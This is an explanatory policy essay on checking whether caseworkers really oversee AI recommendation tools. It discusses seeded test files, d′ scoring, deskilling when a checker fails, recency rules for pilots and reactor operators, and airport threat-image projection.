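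Hiding the output for a while on live files gives staff regular practice at the part of the job that the tool would otherwise do. The software must reliably record which files it treated this way, because missing labels ruined the best comparison in the study of morning and afternoon meetings. It can also make decisions better. *Beyond AI advice* analyses a method in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person decides only if they disagree. If each is right 75 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the final answer is right 84 percent of the time:

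0.75 × 0.75 + 2 × (0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.84.

The gain would be smaller in practice, since people and tools that read the same file tend to make some of the same mistakes.

Recorded reasons make these numbers easier to interpret. The Swedish form covered only removals from the coaching list. It would be fairer to ask for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the tool, so that disagreeing does not always mean more writing. The agency should also log corrected inputs, since a correction can fix a recommendation without an override. In the UK, the ICO's *Human review* guidance on auditing AI tells organisations to log what reviewers do to challenge or override a system, and the considerations behind their final decisions. It lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option, which is quite close to a seeded case.

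Agencies should report results separately for staff who joined after the launch, and compare them with the results of earlier recruits after the same time in the job. An agency that has given everyone the tool could still choose some new recruits at random to work without it for their first six months, then test everyone. The Home Office, for example, could do this with its interview summaries, though recruits without the tool would spend about 23 more minutes on each transcript.

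Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding standard, synergy, which requires people and the AI together to perform better than either does alone. Most Swedish caseworkers would not have met it. An agency following the plan could check whether it meets this standard by also scoring the tool alone on the same files.

### How a better tool can leave weaker staff

Testing unaided skill matters even if performance with the tool is excellent. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with a better automated checker caught far fewer errors when the checker first failed, because it had practised less. Skill faded by 15 percent each period unless the organisation paid to renew it. The organisation kept all its routine practice with the weaker checker but none with the best one, when it paid only for a little training.

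In the model, this was a reasonable trade-off. Over a long run that included failures, the organisation with the best checker missed 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. It did worse only during the failures, when it missed 41.3 percent against 23.0 percent. An agency might accept that if failures are rare and it can postpone decisions until the tool is back. An agency that can't postpone them could set a minimum for unaided performance. In the simulation, requiring staff always to be able to detect half of all errors without the checker raised the total cost by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker and did not raise it for the others.

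A casework tool can fail while it is still running. A war might bring asylum seekers from a country that the tool handles badly, or a database fault might corrupt its scores, as happened in Allegheny County, apparently without the hotline workers noticing. Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing the tool alone on new cases, because a fall in its d′ would reveal such a failure.

Measuring skill as d′² has the advantage that the scores of independent sources of evidence add up. Staff who detect 50 percent of errors unaided, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, have a d′ of 1.64 and a d′² of 2.7. If the checker alone has a d′² of 6.25, the two together should reach about 9, which is a d′ of 3 and a detection rate of 91 percent at the same false-alarm rate. A lower combined score suggests either that staff are not making full use of the checker, perhaps because they defer to it, or that they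 and the checker rely on the same evidence. In casework they will often rely on the same evidence, so a low combined score is a weak sign of deference.

Retraining after a failure takes time, so staff need spare skill beforehand. If skill fades by 10 percent per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, staff need to start with 1/0.9³, or 1.37, times the minimum skill to avoid falling below it. Departures also reduce skill, so an office with high turnover would need a larger margin. Until retraining takes effect, staff can override more readily. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increased detection at the start of a failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent for the organisation with the best checker. A benefits office that did this would catch more errors but delay many more sound claims.

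### The test that Gan and Gan propose

Gan and Gan also propose a study that could test the idea on real staff. Researchers would measure the expertise of many teams, then introduce an automated checker to the teams in random order. They would record how much each team relied on the checker and how much practice and training the team got, and would periodically test the teams with the checker switched off. They would also randomly assign some teams to extra training, to see whether it prevents a decline.

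The model predicts that people will perform worse unaided only where the checker reduces their practice enough. If teams practise less and stay just as good, skill in that task may not fade much. If a little training maintains their skill, a better tool need not weaken it. If people and the checker make the same errors, the assumption that their evidence can be added together is wrong.

To estimate how fast skill fades, the researchers would relate each team's score to its previous score and to its records of practice and training. Random error in the scores would make skill look less durable than it is. Gan and Gan propose splitting each test into two halves and using one half to correct for the noise in the other. Even so, the standard error of d′² from a single test with 100 wrong and 100 right cases is about 0.8, while the loss in their illustration is 0.37 per period. The study would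 therefore need large tests, many teams or long gaps between tests.

Random order is a fair way to introduce a tool that every office will eventually get, and it would have answered many of the questions that the Polish colonoscopy study left open. But once the last team has the tool, there is no comparison group. If the rollout takes two years, the study can compare teams whose experience of the tool differs by two years at most. Deskilling that took five years to appear would be hard to distinguish from other changes over the same period. An agency could still make a long-term comparison by randomly choosing some teams to do a fixed share of their files unaided for as long as it uses the tool. This would show whether regular practice makes a difference, though not what happens without the tool.

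### What pilots and reactor operators have to do

Some safety regulators already require recent practice. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an operator at a nuclear power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year. They practise some emergencies annually, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and others every two years, often on a simulator. If a test exposes a weakness, their training programme must retrain them.

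The airline rules in the eCFR require a pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aeroplane they will fly, though those made in an advanced simulator count. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more under a check pilot, including one takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot must then certify that the pilot is proficient.

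A similar rule for caseworkers could set a minimum number of unaided files per quarter, with a supervised return for anyone who falls below it. The reactor operators' minimum of seven 8-hour shifts is about a tenth of a full-time quarter. For a DBS triage caseworker, who handles around 75 referrals a month, a tenth would be about 22 files a quarter. Nobody has shown that a tenth is enough. The comparison is also loose, because a reactor operator's shift counts even if automation did most of the work. If a benefits agency copied that rule literally, caseworkers could meet it by accepting recommendations all day.

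Aviation shows why the agency has to count the right kind of practice. Gan and Gan report that in 2013 the US regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Counting how much people practice doesn't show that they are competent either, so reactor operators also take tests. An agency should treat the minimum amount of practice as a way to maintain skills, and change it if scores on the unaided test fall.

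### Guns and bombs that do not exist

The airport system tests screeners while they do their ordinary work. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, it added an image of a threat to 2.9 percent of X-ray images. When a screener pressed the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately showed her whether the item was a planted image. If it was, she inspected the bag again with the planted image removed. This gives screeners the frequent feedback that caseworkers lack.

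The scores are related to real performance. Buser and colleagues compared them with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79 percent of the covert items, a lower rate than for planted images, so the scores overstate how much they catch.

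It also leaves out false alarms, which an agency needs to measure too. The study had no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for harmless reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and a screener could avoid the training by calling more bags suspicious without getting any better at finding bombs. An agency that rewarded caseworkers for their hit rate would create the same incentive, because a caseworker could score 100 percent by overriding every recommendation.

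### Files without an agreed right answer

Each seeded case needs a right answer, but casework often has several plausible ones. The agency must state which kind of error each file contains, such as a poor forecast or a breach of its own rules, and report the results for each kind separately. Unfair recommendations are harder still. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that signal detection can cover them, but only after someone chooses a standard of fairness.

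A faulty answer key makes caseworkers look less competent than they are. If the key is wrong for one in ten of the 600 cases, caseworkers with a true *H* of 70 percent and *F* of 10 percent will appear to have 64 and 16 percent, and their measured d′ will be 1.35 instead of 1.8. If the people writing the key became less careful over the years, the agency would measure a decline in its caseworkers' competence that had not happened.

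Several experts should therefore judge each file separately, and the agency should keep only the files on which they agree. This may be difficult at the Home Office, where most of the technical specialists' own work failed to satisfy senior caseworkers. Keeping only those files also leaves out the hardest cases, so a good score would show that staff catch clear errors, such as a misread date or a missing allegation, but would show little about how they handle close calls. The score is still useful because an overseer who misses clear errors is unlikely to do better on subtle ones.

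### Keeping tests away from real people

An agency can test caseworkers with deliberately wrong recommendations, but it should use copies of closed files with the names changed, or invented people, and never live claims. The software should reveal the test as soon as the caseworker finishes, before anyone sends a letter or makes a phone call. Tests of facial recognition operators should not plant false alerts during a live operation, because officers might stop a stranger within seconds. The operators could instead work through recordings with a time limit.

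Hiding the tool's output can also do harm if the tool is useful. Children in the Colorado trial had fewer injuries when teams could see the score. The agency can avoid most of that risk by hiding the output only until the team has recorded its own view, which delays the case by a few minutes. Even that might be too long for a woman who may be in danger that evening, so the agency should not hide the output in urgent cases.

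Time spent on test files also delays decisions for people who are waiting, which is a good reason not to test more than the results require.

### Caseworkers who learn to recognise a test

If staff can tell which files are tests, they will be careful only with those. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from a European airport. About a third looked wrong. For example, a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lay where no terrorist would hide it. The problem was more common for loose items in a tray (65 percent) than for bags (8 percent).

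An invented benefit claim could look wrong in similar ways, with a tidier history than real claimants have or an address nobody recognises. The best source of seeded errors is the tool's own rejected output, such as the Home Office's failed summaries, because it contains mistakes the tool really makes.

People also remember test items. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, but the average hit rate still rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had seen the images before. An agency could distinguish improvement from memory by always including some new files and comparing scores on new and reused ones. A growing gap would mean staff were remembering answers. The agency should also have experts re-examine a random sample of ordinary decisions, as a rough equivalent of the airport's covert tests.

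Staff should know, as screeners do, that the agency plants test files, even if they don't know which ones. Testing them secretly would spare the agency an awkward conversation at the start, but it would lose a great deal of trust when someone found out.

### Quotas and costs

The effect of setting a target for overrides would depend on the caseworker. If Carin, who catches 17 of 200 errors and spoils one right recommendation, lowered her threshold until she overrode as often as Anna, she would correct 63 more errors and make 19 new mistakes. If Björn, who chooses files no better than at random, doubled his override rate from 10 to 20 percent, he would correct 20 more errors and make 80 new mistakes. The target would look equally successful in both cases. It would also make the override log useless as evidence, since nobody could tell which overrides reflected real doubt. An agency would do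 better to set no such target, use the test results to fix training, caseloads and software, and take action over an individual only after a much longer test.

The extra work is considerable but not unreasonable. The DBS handles about 14,400 referrals a year, so 600 seeded cases would add roughly 4 percent to its caseload, at the top of the usual 1 to 4 percent range for planted images at airports. At two hours a file, each of its 16 caseworkers would spend about 75 hours a year on them, or two working weeks. Each would see only 12 or 13 wrong recommendations, far too few to score caseworkers individually.

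Experts would also need time to write and check the files. The agency could save some of that time by seeding only the 200 errors and estimating the false-alarm rate from ordinary files whose recommendations the experts have confirmed as correct. A small council would not have the resources to do even this alone, but councils that use the same software could share one set of files and combine their results.
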